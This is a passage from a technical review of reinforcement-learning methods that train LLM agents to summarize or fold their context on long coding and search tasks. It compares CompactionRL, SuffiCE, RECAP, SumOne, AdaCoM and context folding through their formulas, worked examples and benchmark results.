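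CompactionRL also changes how much weight each token has in the update. ReSum-GRPO's formula gives every segment the same weight, while CompactionRL and the published formula for SUPO weight all tokens equally. Suppose a relay consists of 10,000 tokens of work, a 500-token summary and 8,000 more tokens of work, counting only tokens the model wrote. If these three parts had equal weights, each summary token would count 20 times as much as a token in the first part, and the summary would make up a third of the update. With equal token weights, the summary's share is 2.7%.

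### How far away the reward is

To turn the critic's estimates into advantages, PPO usually uses *generalized advantage estimation*, or GAE. Let $V(s_t)$ be the critic's estimate before token $t$, and let $r_t$ be any reward that arrives with that token. GAE first measures how much the prospects changed, and then adds up the later changes with decreasing weights:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

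Both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ lie between 0 and 1, and CompactionRL sets $\gamma=1$. If $\lambda$ is 0, the advantage of a token is the immediate change in the critic's estimate. If $\lambda$ is 1, the intermediate estimates cancel, and the advantage is the final reward minus $V(s_t)$. For values in between, the change $l$ tokens later has a weight of $\lambda^l$. Hou and colleagues skip the tool outputs in this sum, because the model didn't write them and the critic's estimates there would only add noise.

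Dividing credit across a relay is difficult because the training program stores its segments as separate texts, while the reward arrives only at the end of the last one. The obvious fix, attaching the final reward to the end of every segment and running GAE on each separately, gives the reward almost full weight at the last word of the summary. GAE on the joined relay would have reduced that weight, because the successor wrote another 8,000 tokens before the reward arrived.

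Li and colleagues correct for the missing distance. They compute the advantage within the segment and multiply it by the factor that the later tokens would have contributed:

$$\hat A^{\text{cross}}_{i,t}=(\gamma\lambda)^{N_i}\,\hat A^{\text{local}}_{i,t}$$

Here $i$ is the segment, and $N_i$ is the number of trained tokens in all the segments after it. In the example, we assume $\lambda=1-1/30{,}000$.

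| Segment | Trained tokens | Trained tokens after it | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stretch of work | 10,000 | 8,500 | 0.75 |
| Summary | 500 | 8,000 | 0.77 |
| Final stretch of work | 8,000 | 0 | 1 |

The factor depends only on what comes after the segment, so the first stretch and the summary have nearly the same factor. It can fall much further in a longer run. With 30,000 tokens still to come, it would be 0.37.

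The following example shows how this affects a good summary in a relay that fails. Suppose the critic estimates the chance of success at 0.6 just before the summary and 0.7 when the successor starts from it. For simplicity, treat the summary as a single action and assume the estimate stays at 0.7 until the tests run at the end.

| Method for the summary's advantage | Relay succeeds | Relay fails |
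|---|---|---|
| Within the segment, uncorrected | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| Within the segment, corrected | +0.31 | −0.46 |
| GAE on the joined relay, same λ | +0.33 | −0.44 |
| GAE on the joined relay, λ = 0 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

In this case, the correction comes close to GAE on the joined relay. It is less accurate when the outcome becomes clear soon after the boundary. If the critic's estimate had jumped to 1 or dropped to 0 within the successor's first few tokens, GAE on the joined relay would have given about +0.40 or −0.60, and the uncorrected numbers would have been right. The correction also can't account for the rise from 0.6 to 0.7, because the calculation within the segment doesn't use the successor's starting position.

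The summary gets credit for improving a failed relay's prospects only in the last row. With $\lambda$ close to 1, a good summary is still penalized for its successor's mistake. CompactionRL therefore doesn't remove the weakness of a shared reward in any single relay, but it does improve the baseline. Unlike GRPO's group average, the critic's estimate reflects how well this relay was going when the segment began. A summary that turns a run with an estimate of 0.1 into a success has a corrected advantage of 0.69, compared with only 0.08 if the estimate was already 0.9.

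With a lower $\lambda$, the credit a summary receives would depend less on its successor's luck and more on the critic's value estimate. A critic that overrated confident notes would train the model to write them, whether or not they helped. Critics are also unreliable early in training. Hou and colleagues found that they had to train theirs on a large amount of data before reinforcement learning began, and *Li²SAO* (2026) treats the errors of an uncalibrated critic as the central problem of this kind of training.

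### Why λ is not a discount

Any preference for early rewards would come from the *discount factor* $\gamma$, not from $\lambda$, which produces the factors of 0.75 and 0.77. $\gamma$ is part of the objective, so if it is below 1, a later success is worth less and the model can get a higher return by finishing sooner. At $\gamma=0.99999$, a success after 18,500 tokens would be worth 0.83. In CompactionRL $\gamma$ is 1, so a success is worth 1 whenever it comes.

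$\lambda$ appears only in the estimate of the advantage, where it trades bias against variance. According to *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), which introduced the method, setting $\lambda=1$ adds no bias however poor the critic is, but the updates are noisy. At $\lambda=0$ the updates are usually much less noisy, but any error in the critic can bias them. With an exact critic, $\lambda$ would not affect the average update. Training an early instance with $\lambda<1$ therefore does not teach it to give less weight to later outcomes.

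The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 0.95 as a common starting point for $\lambda$. In a relay, that would cut the weight of a reward 90 tokens away to about 1%, and the training signal for text written thousands of tokens earlier would come almost entirely from the critic. Li and colleagues instead use $\lambda=1-1/(1.5\,l)$, where $l$ is the length in tokens. This moves $\lambda$ closer to 1 as the text gets longer, so that a reward $l$ tokens away always keeps about half its weight. The value in the example corresponds to a length of 20,000 tokens.

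Unlike $\lambda$ itself, the correction shrinks the updates for early segments even if the critic is perfect. With $\gamma=1$, it is right to train early segments on the final reward. The uncorrected updates, which attach that reward to every segment, are noisy, but averaged over many relays they push towards better summaries. The correction reduces the useful signal along with the noise, so early text has less influence on the update and the last segment has more.

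It can also make training reinforce summaries that lead to quick successes more than those that lead to slow ones, although the objective gives both the same value. At the example's $\lambda$, a summary keeps 88% of its advantage if the successor finishes within 4,000 tokens but only 59% if the successor needs 16,000. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method is "an approximation to full-trajectory credit assignment".

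### What CompactionRL achieved

Li and colleagues have revised their results slightly since the first version of the paper. The gains for GLM-4.5-Air changed from 7.0 to 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and from 3.1 to 4.9 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and those for GLM-4.7-Flash are almost unchanged. All the SWE-bench figures come from the same random sample of 200 of the benchmark's 500 issues. In the table below, every model can compact its context during the test.

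| Training | Flash, SWE-bench | Flash, Terminal-Bench | Air, SWE-bench | Air, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.5 ± 1.2% | 13.5 ± 0.9% | 59.8 ± 1.9% | 21.3 ± 1.6% |
| PPO without compaction | 48.2 ± 0.5% | 12.4 ± 0.9% | 62.5 ± 1.1% | 23.6 ± 0.9% |
| CompactionRL, summary tokens left out | 54.5 ± 1.2% | 12.4 ± 0.0% | 64.5 ± 2.4% | 21.7 ± 2.8% |
| CompactionRL | 56.0 ± 0.4% | 20.2 ± 0.9% | 66.4 ± 0.7% | 26.2 ± 2.1% |

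The ± figures are standard deviations over repeated tests of a trained model, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. Li and colleagues trained with two random seeds and say that performance was similar, but they give no numbers.

Ordinary PPO raised GLM-4.7-Flash's SWE-bench score within a single context window from 47.3% to 52.5%. When it had to compact its context, the trained model scored 48.2%, below the untrained model's 50.5%. Skill within one window evidently doesn't carry over by itself to work that continues after compaction, at least for the smaller model.

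The third row separates the effect of training the model to write summaries from the effect of training it to use them. In those runs, the model worked from its own summaries during training, but Li and colleagues left the summary tokens out of the update. On SWE-bench, these runs achieved 4.0 points of Flash's 5.5-point gain and 4.7 points of Air's 6.6-point gain. Including the summary tokens added the remaining 1.5 and 1.9 points, which are small relative to the spread. Most of the improvement therefore came from changes other than better summary writing, such as better use of the summaries or better coding between boundaries.

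On Terminal-Bench, training the summary tokens made more difference. When training left them out, neither model did noticeably better than its untrained version. Including them raised Flash's score 7.8 points above the third row, well beyond the spread. Air gained 4.5 points, which is less certain because the standard deviations are 2.8 and 2.1. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so Flash's gain amounts to about seven more tasks solved.

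The small effect on SWE-bench is a little surprising, because Li and colleagues had found that borrowed summaries alone could move Flash's score between 49.0% and 55.5%. Better summaries raised the untrained model's score by up to five points. Perhaps a model that has practised working from mediocre summaries gains less from good ones, like the successor in the two-note example that could recover the missing facts.

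### Which parts made the difference

For GLM-4.5-Air, Li and colleagues also removed individual parts of the method and compared it with their own implementation of SUPO.

| GLM-4.5-Air, with compaction | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 59.8 ± 1.9% | 21.3 ± 1.6% |
| SUPO | 61.8 ± 1.8% | 21.3 ± 0.9% |
| CompactionRL without equal token weights | 60.0 ± 1.2% | 21.3 ± 2.4% |
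| CompactionRL without the cross-segment correction | 63.0 ± 1.4% | 22.5 ± 2.4% |
| CompactionRL | 66.4 ± 0.7% | 26.2 ± 2.1% |

Equal token weights mattered most. Without them, the gain disappeared on both benchmarks, so how a program averages its losses can matter more than how it estimates advantages. The cross-segment correction added 3.4 points on SWE-bench, or about seven of the 200 issues, which is clearly more than the spread between tests. It added 3.7 points on Terminal-Bench, but this is weaker evidence because the standard deviations were above 2 both with and without the correction.

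CompactionRL beat SUPO by 4.6 and 4.9 points on the two benchmarks. The comparison was fair in resources, since both methods used the same tasks and nearly the same number of attempts and generated tokens, and SUPO took slightly more computing time. Li and colleagues attribute the lead to the critic. But without the correction, CompactionRL still had its critic and led SUPO by only 1.2 points on each benchmark, which is within the spread. The critic seems to have helped much only when combined with the correction.

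Some of PPO's lead may also be unrelated to segment boundaries. Hou and colleagues compared their PPO method with an improved GRPO on another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in a single 128,000-token context. PPO reached 29.8% on SWE-bench Verified and GRPO reached 27.0%, so a critic can help on long coding tasks even when the run isn't split into segments.

A further experiment trained GLM-4.5-Air without compaction in a 160,000-token window.

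| GLM-4.5-Air, training | SWE-bench, compacting | SWE-bench, one 160K window | Terminal-Bench, compacting | Terminal-Bench, one 160K window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO in a 160K window | 62.8 ± 2.8% | 64.0 ± 0.8% | 23.2 ± 2.8% | 22.1 ± 1.4% |
| CompactionRL, 80K × 4 | 66.4 ± 0.7% | 61.8 ± 1.5% | 26.2 ± 2.1% | 24.2 ± 1.4% |

On SWE-bench, with each model tested the way it was trained, CompactionRL leads the long-window model by 2.4 points. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, which used a plain final reward and a much smaller model, the long-window agent stayed ahead of the one using compaction. But their two agents had the same total token budget, 128,000. CompactionRL's four windows of 80,000 tokens give it twice the budget of the 160,000-token agent, so its lead may partly reflect longer runs. On Terminal-Bench it leads by 3.0 or 4.1 points, depending on how the long-window model is tested,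 and the spreads are again large.

CompactionRL's gains also depend on compaction at test time. When Li and colleagues gave the trained Air model only a single 80,000-token window, it solved 59.1% of the SWE-bench issues, close to the untrained model's 57.8%. One compaction raised this to 65.3%, and three raised it to 66.4%. Dropping the two retained turns at test time lowered the score by only 0.4 points, less than the spread. The summaries apparently contained most of what the successor needed from those turns, or the successor could recover the rest from the files.

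### Longer summaries

During training, the summaries grew longer and more detailed when Li and colleagues included the summary tokens in the update, and became shorter when they left those tokens out. The final reward thus seems to favour detail in this set-up, whereas Cursor's trained model did well with summaries of about 1,000 tokens. Reasoning per turn also grew with full CompactionRL and shrank in the other runs. The full version needed fewer compactions and tool calls than the version with untrained summaries, which suggests that its successors spent less effort finding things out again.

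Longer summaries aren't necessarily more accurate, so Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 grade summaries from 79 samples on a scale from 0 to 5. The CompactionRL model's summaries averaged 3.52, and those of the model trained without compaction averaged 3.30. The difference of 0.22 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.42, so it is probably real but may be very small. The score for keeping the task's requirements improved most, from 3.67 to 4.00, while the score for recording past failures rose only from 3.38 to 3.48. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding summary tokens, because the lower-scoring model was trained without any compaction.

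In one of the printed cases, the model trained without compaction hit a database error and later ran the tests successfully, but its summary reported the old error as the current state. The successor went on debugging a problem that no longer existed, and the attempt failed. In its own attempt, the CompactionRL model recorded which writes to a file had failed and how they had corrupted the source code. Its successor repaired the file and finished the task.

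### Credit from citations

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) keeps GRPO and doesn't use a critic. When the context fills up, the model writes a summary and cites the numbers of the earlier turns that provided important evidence. If the relay succeeds, those turns normally get a larger advantage than the rest.

A model could exploit this by citing everything, so Yin and colleagues compare citations across all attempts at the same question. They treat two searches as the same if they return largely the same documents. A cited search gets a further boost if at least two successful attempts and no failed attempts cite it. If both successful and failed attempts cite it, it loses its extra credit. If at least two failed attempts and no successful attempts cite it, it can get an extra penalty, which they reduce as training goes on.

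On 83 held-out questions from BrowseComp-Plus, Self-Credit beat the strongest competing method by 8.5 points (about seven questions) with Qwen3-8B and by 5.6 points (about five questions) with Qwen3-32B. The competing methods included SUPO and ECHO.

Self-Credit compares searches and other tool calls across attempts, which lets it make finer distinctions among the searches, but it does not compare summaries. A summary's credit still depends on whether the relay as a whole succeeded. In a successful relay, every summary automatically counts as cited and gets extra credit, even if it left out something important. In a failed relay, every summary gets the ordinary negative advantage, however accurate it was.

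## Separate rewards for the summary

A score that depends only on whether the relay succeeds provides little training signal when almost every relay fails. Suppose half of the first instance's notes are good, and an untrained successor finishes the task 4% of the time after a good note and 1% of the time after a bad one. About 82% of groups of eight attempts will then contain no successes, and GRPO will assign zero advantage to every attempt in those groups.

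*SuffiCE* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this the summarization cold-start problem. A relay may fail because the summary left out a fact or because the successor had every fact and decided badly, and the score is 0 either way. *ACON* (2025), an earlier method for compressing agents' histories, faced the same difficulty because there is no correct summary to compare with and the reward comes only at the end. Developers can get past the cold start by training the model to imitate a stronger model's summaries, as Wu and colleagues did for their fixed summarizer, but new kinds of task may need new examples. Several groups have instead given the summary its own reward.

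### Holding the summary back

In SuffiCE (Suffix-Compatibility Estimation), the model writes a summary when the context reaches its limit, then takes three more actions with the full history still in context. The program calculates how probable those actions would have been if the model had been given only the task, the summary and the latest observation. If the summary contains what the actions depended on, they should be about as probable as they were with the full history.

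Let $H$ be the full context, $H'$ the shortened one, and $\sigma$ the three actions with their results. The reward for summary $z$ is

$$R_z^{\text{suffice}}=\log\pi_\theta(\sigma\mid H')-\log\pi_\theta(\sigma\mid H)$$

where each log-probability is an average over the tokens of an action and then over the actions. The tool results drop out, because the environment's reply to an action doesn't depend on which text the model has read.

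In the TypeError case, the next action might be to rerun one of the two failing tests. Suppose the tokens of that command have a typical probability of 0.80 given the full history. With a summary that names the test, the probability is 0.76 and the reward is $\ln(0.76/0.80)=-0.05$. With a summary that mentions only "some failing tests", the probability is 0.20 and the reward is −1.39. These rewards don't depend on whether the bug is eventually fixed.

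Xue and colleagues prove that the expected difference, before averaging over tokens, is the negative of the KL divergence between the two contexts' predictions for the three actions. The KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. To extend the result to the rest of the relay, they assume that the model would behave the same with either context after these three actions. This is a strong assumption for coding, where the reason a patch failed may not matter until ten steps later, and only the final reward covers such details.

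After the three actions, the program replaces the older history with the summary but keeps those actions and their results word for word. The successor therefore never has to take the steps used to grade the summary, and the reward helps only to the extent that later steps need the same information. In principle, a summary could score well by predicting the next three commands, but those predictions would be out of date by the time the successor read them.

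Copying the whole history would earn a reward of about 0, which is the best possible average. Xue and colleagues therefore add a reward for staying within a length budget:

$$R_z^{\text{budget}}=-\operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{|z|-512}{1024-512},\,0,\,1\right)$$

A summary of up to 512 tokens costs nothing, one of 768 tokens costs 0.5, and one of 1,024 or more costs 1. In the experiments, the summary's total advantage is

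$$A_z=A^{\text{outcome}}+A_z^{\text{suffice}}+A_z^{\text{budget}}$$

The first term is the usual GRPO advantage of the whole relay, which is all that ordinary actions receive. The other two compare the summary's rewards with those of all other summaries from the same group of attempts, and the program limits $A_z^{\text{suffice}}$ to the range from −3 to 3. The writer is rewarded both for the relay's success and for preserving what it would have done next. If all attempts fail, $A^{\text{outcome}}$ is 0, but if the group contained only the two summaries above, the one that names the test would still get +1 and the other −1. The model can therefore learn to record the test's name before any relay has succeeded.

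### What the extra reward achieved

Xue and colleagues tested SuffiCE on household tasks described in text (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and simulated science experiments (SciWorld). Compaction started at between 5,000 and 14,000 tokens, so these relays are much shorter than those on SWE-bench. The group adapted the two baselines with compaction from SUPO (GRPO) and CompactionRL (PPO). The table gives success rates for ALFWorld and average task scores for WebShop and SciWorld.

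| Model and benchmark | GRPO, no compaction | GRPO, compaction | PPO, compaction | SuffiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ALFWorld | 78.1% | 81.0% | 79.3% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, WebShop | 82.9% | 77.1% | 78.4% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, SciWorld | 65.5% | 72.8% | 75.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld | 90.7% | 94.3% | 95.7% | 97.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WebShop | 84.0% | 86.4% | 84.8% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SciWorld | 74.9% | 81.5% | 80.4% | 85.1% |

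SuffiCE scores 2.6 to 7.3 points higher than GRPO with compaction. The evidence for a cold-start problem is clearest for Qwen3-4B on WebShop, where adding compaction made both GRPO and PPO worse. Poor early summaries don't always prevent learning, though. On ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-7B with compaction started at 38.1%, and training with only the final reward raised it to 94.3%.

The ablations, all with Qwen2.5-7B on SciWorld, show that the final reward had taught the model little about summarizing. GRPO with the model's own summaries scored 81.5%, compared with 81.2% for a version that wrote no summaries and kept only the last turn.

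| Version of SuffiCE | Score | Average summary length |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 85.1% | 157 tokens |
| No compatibility reward | 80.7% | 102 tokens |
| No length budget | 80.1% | 329 tokens |
| Compares one action instead of three | 80.6% | 159 tokens |
| Compares five actions | 84.2% | 151 tokens |

The version without the compatibility reward also delays its summaries and keeps three recent turns, so the 4.4-point difference comes from the reward rather than the delay. The method does seem to need a window of more than one action.

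When the model was trained on the final reward alone, its summaries became very short, averaging about 60 tokens, and lost useful detail. CompactionRL's summaries grew longer in training. Xue and colleagues checked what share of the three-word sequences that later actions reused from the old history, such as object names and command arguments, appeared in the summary. The untrained model kept 28.6% of them, the model trained on the final reward 8.8%, and the SuffiCE model 76.9%.

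If better summaries explain the gains, SuffiCE's advantage over GRPO should grow with the number of compactions. For Qwen2.5-7B on SciWorld, it grew from 1.8 points in runs without compaction to 8.2 in runs with two or more. For Qwen3-4B, however, the advantage was only 0.3 points in runs with two or more compactions, and SuffiCE did worse than GRPO in runs with exactly one. These comparisons are imperfect because the methods compact on different tasks.

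With the extra calculation, a training step took only 5.7% longer than with GRPO and compaction, partly because shorter rollouts made up for some of the time spent on scoring.

### Other ways to reward preservation

Judging a compressed prompt by how well it preserves the model's predictions is an older idea, which *REMORY* (2026) traces to work by Wingate and colleagues in 2022. Jiang and colleagues use it in RECAP, the method they developed to improve on the plain final reward. SuffiCE grades the summary on actions taken with the full history. RECAP lets the successor continue from the summary and then measures how far its predictions differ from those the same model would make with the full history. The summary gets a higher reward for a smaller difference, and the successor also gets credit for each token:

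$$A^{\text{SD}}=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid H)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid H')}$$

This trains the successor to choose the tokens that the full-history model would find more probable. The ablation with Qwen3.5-4B separates the two signals.

| Added to the final reward | Search questions | Coding | Summary length (search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.2% | 46.8% | 1,146 |
| Reward for the summary | 56.7% | 47.9% | 1,788 |
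| Training of the successor | 60.3% | 47.1% | 468 |
| Both | 62.8% | 51.1% | 709 |

In RECAP, the summary reward did little by itself, and on search it made the summaries much longer. Adding both signals gave 4.6 points on search and 4.3 on coding, so the summary reward seems to be useful there only when the successor also learns to use the summary. SuffiCE gained more than RECAP did from rewarding the summary alone, perhaps because of its length budget, but the models and tasks differ too much to be sure.

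In *CoMem*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) train a separate, smaller model to write the summaries while the main agent keeps working. They reward the smaller model when the main agent, whose weights stay fixed, acts as it would have with the full history.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, leave the agent out of training altogether. They divide old histories into blocks of about 512 tokens and hide half of the blocks. A fixed 9-billion-parameter model tries to reconstruct the hidden blocks from the summary and the remaining text. A judge model then grades each reconstruction for recall $r_i$ (how much of the original it recovered) and precision $p_i$ (how much of it the original supports). With $M$ hidden blocks, the summarizer's reward is

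$$R(S)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(r_i+p_i)-\lambda\frac{|S|}{L_{\max}}$$

where $|S|$ is the summary's length, $L_{\max}$ its maximum, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for length. The writer, which has only 2 billion parameters, earns reward for preserving the record itself, whether or not a successor will need it. The details of an irrelevant web page can count as much as the name of a failing test.

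Even so, the summaries work well in practice. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the agent, SumOne solved 59% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 63% for the full history, 56% for the agent's own summaries and 57% for CoMem's. On DeepSearchQA, a web-research benchmark, its F1 score was 0.48, compared with 0.52 for the full history, 0.44 for the agent's own summaries and 0.32 for CoMem's. It cost about a quarter as much as using the full history. When Zhang, Li and colleagues had a judge rate the summaries directly instead of checking reconstructions, the results fell to 54% on SWE-bench Verified and 0.41 on DeepSearchQA. Testing what a reader can recover from a summary therefore seems more reliable than asking whether the summary looks good.

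### Rewarding what happens after the summary

Other methods keep later success as the main reward and try to measure it more precisely. In *ContextPilot*, the model decides when to write a note, delete a message or fold away its history. *ContextPilot* illustrates the weakness of a shared score with two examples from an earlier agent. On one question, the agent took no notes but found the right answer through repeated searches. On another, it took orderly notes and deleted what it no longer needed, but gave the wrong answer.

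The training program therefore starts extra continuations from selected edits, mainly those that changed the length of the context or the model's uncertainty the most. The reward for an intermediate state $S$, which follows an edit, is the average over the set $\mathcal{T}(S)$ of complete attempts that pass through it:

$$R(S)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}(S)|}\sum_{T\in\mathcal{T}(S)}R(T)$$

The writer's reward is thus based on later success, averaged over several continuations. In the two-note example, a single continuation pushed the update in the wrong direction 25% of the time. With four continuations per note and the same baseline, this drops to about 13%.

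With Qwen3-8B, this finer credit assignment raised scores by 0.8 to 3.1 points on four long-context question-answering tests. On web search, ContextPilot beat the paper's retrained version of SUPO by 2.0 points with one model and 1.0 with another. Those leads also include the benefit of ContextPilot's larger set of tools for managing context.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) also branch their rollouts in ReSum, a method for mathematical reasoning. Wu and colleagues' 2025 web-search method has the same name but is otherwise unrelated. Where the model has started a summary by itself, the program removes the opening phrase and has the model continue without it. At other points, the program inserts a phrase such as "In summary". This lets it compare outcomes with and without a summary from the same starting text. For each attempt, it computes one advantage relative to the attempts that contain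 summaries and another relative to those that don't, then adds the two.

The writer gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. It also gets a bonus of up to 0.2 for summarizing, even if the answer is wrong, so training can encourage summaries that don't help. Still, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.6% under GRPO to 41.6%, and answers were 18.6% shorter than with the strongest competing method. These results are weak evidence about compaction, because the old text stays in the context and the model can still find a number that the summary leaves out.

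*Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Yi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents AdaCoM, which trains a separate model to manage the context of a fixed agent. Before each of the agent's steps, the 4-billion-parameter manager can rewrite, merge or delete any messages. Its main reward is based on the quality of the agent's final answer. It also gets penalties if the context grows too long or the agent repeats the same tool call, and on one benchmark it gets a bonus when the agent's next search finds a relevant document. These smaller rewards give the manager something to learn from even when every attempt fails. The manager also partly avoids the cold-start problem by first imitating edits from stronger models.

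On BrowseComp-Plus, AdaCoM raised average accuracy across four agents from 24.2% to 33.6%, while an untrained manager lowered it to 22.0%. A trained manager that could only write summaries reached 29.4%. The managers learned to keep different amounts of text for different agents:

| Agent | Accuracy without a manager | Average context the manager left |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.8% | 1,900 tokens |
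| Kimi-K2 | 18.6% | 3,400 tokens |
| Qwen3-Max | 27.8% | 5,200 tokens |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 32.6% | 7,000 tokens |

Yi and colleagues conclude that stronger agents benefit from a more faithful record, while weaker ones reason more reliably with less text. Four agents are too few to establish a general rule, but the researchers also saw this pattern when they moved managers between agents. A manager usually helped most when its new agent was about as capable as the one it was trained with.

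### Faithful notes and wrong plans

Preserving an agent's behaviour is the wrong target when the agent reasons badly over its full history. Without a manager, Kimi-K2 repeated itself in an average of 42.6% of its tool calls per task. A summary that was perfectly faithful in the sense of SuffiCE or CoMem would have made its successor keep repeating itself. AdaCoM instead recorded what the agent had already tried and removed useless results, which made the repetition less common.

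The same can happen with a mistaken plan. Suppose the first instance in the TypeError case is convinced that the fault is on line 42, when in fact another function passes in the wrong type of value. It has edited the line twice without success, and with the full history it would edit it again with probability 0.9. It could write one of two notes:

- The faithful note gives line 42 as the cause and another edit as the next step. A successor that reads it edits the line with probability 0.9.
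- The critical note records the same failed edits but suggests that the cause is probably elsewhere. A successor that reads it edits the line with probability 0.3.

For simplicity, suppose SuffiCE compares only one action, and the first instance does edit line 42 again. The faithful note then gets a compatibility reward of $\ln(0.9/0.9)=0$, and the critical note gets $\ln(0.3/0.9)=-1.10$. Now suppose there are eight attempts, four with each note. One attempt with the faithful note succeeds, and three with the critical note succeed.

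| Average advantage | Faithful note | Critical note |
|---|---|---|
| From the final score | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| From the compatibility reward | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Total | +0.5 | −0.5 |

With SuffiCE's equal weights, training makes the faithful note more probable, even though relays with the critical note succeed three times as often. A reward for preservation alone would favour the faithful note even more strongly. RECAP would also discourage the successor's correct decision to look elsewhere, because the full-history model assigns that decision a low probability. In their coding experiments, however, Jiang and colleagues give the preservation signals a weight of only 0.03.

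In SuffiCE and RECAP, the final score also trains the actions, so the mistake need not last. As the model learns to stop editing the wrong line, the behaviour its summaries must preserve also improves. But the compatibility reward alone can't correct the mistake, and Xue and colleagues warn that it doesn't remove the model's biases or unsafe tendencies.

Rewarding summaries for later success can favour those that help the model abandon misleading evidence or wrong reasoning. *Traverse* (2026), a method for web search, accounts for runs that recover only after their last compaction removes misleading evidence. Wang and colleagues cut off failed solutions partway and had the model continue. Inserting a summary phrase at the cutoff raised the success rate by up to 30%, even though the wrong reasoning was still in the context.

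Success after the boundary also tests whether the next step proposed in the summary fits the facts recorded there. *AutoCompact* (2026) describes a model trained only to imitate examples, whose summary correctly recorded an unresolved syntax error but then proposed finishing without further action. A reconstruction test like SumOne's could give this summary a high score because the error can be recovered from it. A final reward would penalize the summary if the successor followed the advice and submitted broken code, but not if the successor ignored the advice and fixed the error.

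## Folded subtasks, rewritten memories and fixed-length chunks

SUPO and CompactionRL summarize when the context is nearly full, and the instance that writes the summary ends after writing it. A developer can also put the boundary around a subtask, after every step, or after a fixed number of tokens. The choice determines what information is available when the later text is generated and how much the reward for the earlier text depends on the later text.

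### Branches that report back

In context folding, the agent decides when to open a separate context. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method in the same month as SUPO, and the two papers share several authors. The method gives the agent two extra tools. The *branch* tool takes a short description of a subtask and detailed instructions for it. The agent then works on the subtask with its usual tools. The *return* tool takes a message about the outcome. The program deletes the record of the agent's work inside the branch and adds the message to the main thread, which then continues.

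In the TypeError case, the main thread could open a branch to find the cause of the error. The branch reads main.py, runs the tests, and returns a message identifying line 42 as the cause and listing the failing tests. The long test output disappears with the rest of the branch. The main thread keeps the user's request, its plan, the instructions it gave the branch, and the returned message.

A poor summary can lose the whole history, while a poor message from a branch usually wastes only one subtask. The instance that writes a summary stops, and its successor has little to work from except the task, the summary and the state of the files. A branch returns its message to the main thread, which existed before it and still has the original question in context. The main thread can therefore detect that something is missing and open another branch.

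A branch starts with the full text of the main thread, so it doesn't depend on its instructions alone, and information is lost only when the branch returns to the main thread. The program can also reuse its cached computations for the shared text. Branches run one at a time and cannot open further branches.

### Paying branches for the final result

FoldGRPO, the training method, gives the final score to the main thread and all its branches, as SUPO does for its segments. It also subtracts penalties for particular pieces of text. For token $t$ of attempt $i$, the advantage is

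$$\hat A_{i,t}=\frac{\operatorname{clip}(R_i+Q_{i,t},\,0,\,1)-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where $R_i$ is 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise, and $Q_{i,t}$ is the penalty. There are three kinds:

- Once the main thread fills more than half of the context limit, all its tokens get −1, except in the turns that open a branch. This pushes the agent to do its searching and file reading inside branches.
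- If a branch does work outside its assigned subtask, all its tokens get −0.2. A small model, GPT-5-nano, judges this from the branch's instructions and its return message.
- The tokens of a turn with a failed tool call get −1.

Clipping keeps the adjusted score between 0 and 1, so the penalties have no effect in a failed attempt, which already scores 0. In a successful attempt, their effect depends on how often the model solves the task.

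| Text in a successful attempt | Advantage if 2 of 8 attempts succeed | Advantage if 7 of 8 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | +1.73 | +0.38 |
| Branch that left its subtask | +1.27 | −0.23 |
| Failed call or overfull main thread | −0.58 | −2.65 |

On a hard task, training still makes an out-of-scope branch more probable if the attempt succeeds, because the penalty turns the advantage negative only when more than 80% of attempts succeed.

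Sun and colleagues added this penalty because agents often finished a subtask and then continued with the rest of the job in the same branch. A branch told only to find the bug loses some credit if it also fixes it, even though the fix may well help the final result. FoldGRPO rewards each branch for the success of the whole task while penalising it for doing more than the main thread assigned. If this kind of training shapes a model's aims at all, the penalty favours doing one's own part and reporting back over doing whatever helps the final result.

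### What folding achieved

Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B and tested it on 150 held-out questions from BrowseComp-Plus and all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The folding agent had 32,000 tokens of active context and up to ten branches, or about 327,000 tokens in total. The summary agent could also use ten windows of 32,000 tokens.

| Agent and training | BrowseComp-Plus, before → after | SWE-bench Verified, before → after |
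|---|---|---|
| One 32K context, GRPO | 28.6% → 44.6% | 43.6% → 48.0% |
| One 327K context, GRPO | 47.8% → 54.0% | 55.2% → 57.4% |
| Summaries, GRPO | 38.6% → 52.7% | 48.8% → 55.0% |
| Folding, GRPO | 42.0% → 56.7% | 49.2% → 56.4% |
| Folding, FoldGRPO | 42.0% → 62.0% | 49.2% → 58.0% |

The trained summary agent has the same SWE-bench score and the same number of tool calls per task (74.9) as SUPO on the later poster by Lu and colleagues, so both sets of results probably come from one run.

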